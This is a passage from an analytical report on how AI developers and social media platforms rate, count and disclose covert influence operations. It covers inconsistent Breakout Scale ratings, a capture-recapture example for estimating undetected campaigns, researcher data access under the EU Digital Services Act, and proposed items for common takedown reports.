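OpenAI found that the only replies to Nine emdash Line's posts on X and Instagram often came from the operators' own accounts. OpenAI's rating of the operation follows Nimmo's definition closely. Anthropic also followed the definition closely when it rated the Malaysian platform, so ratings are inconsistent within Anthropic's own report as well as between companies.

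The Bangladeshi rating could be defended if independent supporters ran some of the channels where Anthropic found the videos, because their decision to post them would count as spread. But if the operator ran all the channels, the videos had not left the operation. Anthropic did not say which it believed.

The difference matters to anyone who counts ratings. A researcher who found more Category Three operations in 2026 than in 2024 might conclude that influence campaigns had become more successful, even if the only change was that a second company had started using the scale.

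A rating can also be wrong because it rests on misleading evidence. In October 2024, OpenAI put Stop News in Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. The French agency Viginum and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fake. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. A year later, OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

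By then, the operation had moved further into video. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts there had more than four retweets. One of its TikTok videos had 63,300 views, and another had 87. OpenAI found no sign that the videos had spread further. The correction made OpenAI's report more reliable, but it depended on outsiders who could examine the British websites themselves.

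### Clients, costs and AI's share of the work

Companies often trace an operation to a firm without learning who paid it. LKM's customers, the Malaysian platform's buyer and whoever commissioned Iran's fake journalists remain unknown. An AI developer sees the account of the person who does the work, and that person may have no reason to mention the client. If the client pays the firm by bank transfer, neither the developer nor a social media platform will have a record of the payment.

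Cost figures are also rare. Meta publishes ad spending because it sells the ads, but an operation may spend much more on staff, accounts and software. The Burke Institute's operators spent about $6,400 on Meta's ads. If the institute was the project in the Social Design Agency's leaked plan, which is unproven, this would be only about 5% to 8% of the initial six-month budget, depending on the exchange rate.

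OpenAI reported evidence that the Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin American media may have paid for some of the coverage. One article was labeled "sponsored", and a user asked ChatGPT to translate references to Spanish-language receipts. OpenAI did not report the total paid, so readers can't compare the price of a purchased article with the cost of running fake accounts.

The reports also do little to measure how much AI contributed. Anthropic calls the boost an attacker gets from AI "uplift", and in its chapter on hacking it tries to judge this by speed, scale and depth. Its chapter on influence operations describes labor savings but does not measure them.

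Measuring how much AI added to an operation would require information from before the operators began using it. Suppose an employee at a Russian news desk wrote four articles a day without Claude and ten with it. The extra six would be a reasonable estimate of what Claude added, if the employee's hours and duties had not changed. Anthropic could see the text Claude produced but not the operators' earlier output, so it could not make this comparison.

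### Estimating the operations nobody found

The overlap between two companies' findings can, in principle, help estimate how many operations both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose an AI lab finds 20 influence operations in a year, a social media platform finds 15, and three are on both lists. The platform found three of the lab's 20, or 15%. If it finds 15% of all operations, its 15 cases imply a total of 100:

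20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100

The two companies found 32 different operations between them (20 + 15 − 3), so 68 would remain undetected.

The calculation assumes that the companies search independently and can recognize when they have found the same operation. It also assumes that at least one company is as likely to find one operation as any other. The table uses invented numbers to show how the estimate changes when these assumptions fail.

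| Situation | Lab finds | Platform finds | On both lists | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 20 | 15 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| The lab tips off the platform about five more | 20 | 20 | 8 | 50 | 100 |
| The companies fail to match one shared case | 20 | 15 | 2 | 150 | 100 |
| Another 50 operations use private models and the platform misses them | 20 | 15 | 3 | 100 | 150 |

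Tips bias the estimate downward because they create overlap that did not come from independent searches. In the second row, tips lead the platform to remove five operations it would otherwise have missed. This makes the platform look better at finding operations by itself than it is, which halves the estimate even though the true total is unchanged.

Published cases have this problem. In the investigations into Storm-2035, the Burke Institute and the Russian network aimed at Africa, one company had tipped off another. Researchers could exclude such cases from the overlap if every report explained how its investigation began, but many do not.

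Different names for the same campaign could cause the opposite error. Operation Overload and Storm-1679 are the same campaign, and a researcher who counted them separately would miss a shared case and overestimate the total. With only three shared cases, missing one raises the estimate by half.

Operations that run on private models, as CopyCop does, cannot appear on the lab's list. If the platform found them as often as it found others, its own list would be longer and the estimate would rise to include them. In the last row, however, the platform misses them too, perhaps because the operators publish mainly on their own websites. The estimate then leaves out all 50 of these operations.

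An estimate from real reports would therefore be little more than a guess now. The method still helps identify what companies would need to publish, especially the source of each lead and any other names for the same operation.

### What outside researchers can still check

Academic researchers have long relied on takedown data because they rarely know for certain which accounts are covert. In October 2018, Twitter began publishing an archive of suspected state-linked operations, which gave researchers posts to study. But *Disambiguating Disinformation* (2022) criticizes academic work for usually examining a single social network, even though sophisticated campaigns use several. The paper says studying several networks is difficult partly because it takes effort to obtain data from different platforms and put it into a common form.

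*Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data* (2023) reports that researchers may be unable to collect the same data twice, because operators can delete or alter the evidence once a campaign ends. It also reports that data restrictions make it practically impossible to get a full picture of who liked or shared posts with popular political hashtags.

Even a published archive needs ordinary accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) provides such accounts, selected partly through shared hashtags. The paper warns that this method favors more active users and may include cryptocurrency spammers. If a detection program correctly flagged a spammer's coordinated accounts, the result would count as a false alarm because the dataset lists those accounts as ordinary.

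Researchers who train a program on a platform's archive also risk circular reasoning. If the platform catches mainly careless operators, the program will be trained to recognize careless operators. It may score very well on other cases from the same archive and still miss more careful operators.

Current data has become harder to access in some respects. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Tech Policy Press' *The Need to Make Content Moderation Transparent* reports that Meta also ended partnerships with outside researchers, and calls visibility into its moderation "near zero". That is somewhat too strong, since Meta offers approved academic and nonprofit researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library. But many journalists who could use CrowdTangle do not qualify for it.

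Several American teams that might have checked the companies' findings have also closed or shrunk. Stanford University sharply cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August the director of national intelligence announced cuts that included the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt used to lead.

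Research has continued elsewhere, including at Clemson University, Viginum and All Eyes on Wagner. Their work on the data center posts, Stop News and Radio Lengo Songo improved or supported the companies' accounts. But a company that wants its findings checked now has fewer outside groups to ask, and a researcher without a tip or an archive may not know where to start.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks from deliberate manipulation. It also lets researchers request public data, such as posts and engagement figures, and, since October 2025, apply for data that is not public.

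For the second route, a national regulator must first approve the researchers and their project. A team studying the Burke Institute, for instance, could ask the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, to approve a request for records of how many Europeans saw the institute's ads. Meta could ask the regulator to change the request if releasing the data would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk.

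The law covers only research on risks in the EU, so a team studying the Malaysian election platform would have a weaker claim. It also applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. A researcher could not use it to get prompts from an AI developer unless the Commission had designated the developer's service.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The fine shows that the EU is willing to enforce this requirement, but researchers will benefit only if companies then provide complete data in time to be useful.

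### Proposals for common reports

In *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, François and Douek (2021) identified many of these weaknesses before generative AI became common. The platforms' reports grew out of public pressure after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. François and Douek credited the companies with publishing regularly, sharing data and working together, but argued that inconsistencies in the reporting system distort public understanding and create perverse incentives.

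Platforms may have an incentive to investigate less. If a platform doubles its investigative staff, it may find twice as many covert networks, and headlines may then portray it as having the worst problem, while a competitor that hardly looks will have little to report.

A common reporting standard could make the difference visible. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, proposed eight categories of information for online services to report about how they operate. Brandt wants AI labs to publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies have, partly to create a public record and to give journalists, researchers and other companies leads.

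Regular reports would still need complete data and consistent measures. Companies that signed the EU's code on disinformation submitted two sets of reports in 2023, but critics found the data incomplete and impossible to compare across platforms, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Totals are not comparable if, for example, one company counts accounts and another counts posts.

The cases above suggest a few items that every takedown report could include:

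- the number of suspected operations the company investigated, removed and chose to describe
- the source of the first lead, including any tip from another company
- the number of accounts it later restored because it had made a mistake
- other names for the same operation
- the evidence for any Breakout Scale rating, with the operators' own accounts counted separately
- the part of the work that the company knows AI did, and the part it is inferring

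Reporting most of these details would take little extra effort, because investigators need them for their own work. The lead that started an investigation is more sensitive, since describing it precisely could teach operators what to avoid. A company could publish only a broad category, such as "tip" or "automated detection", and give the specifics to an independent auditor.

Companies would probably be most reluctant to disclose how many removals were mistaken, for the same legal and reputational reasons that apply to other moderation errors. An auditor could help here too, by checking a random sample of removed networks and publishing a combined error rate for several companies. This would give readers their first estimate of how often the findings are wrong, though it would not show which company made the most mistakes.
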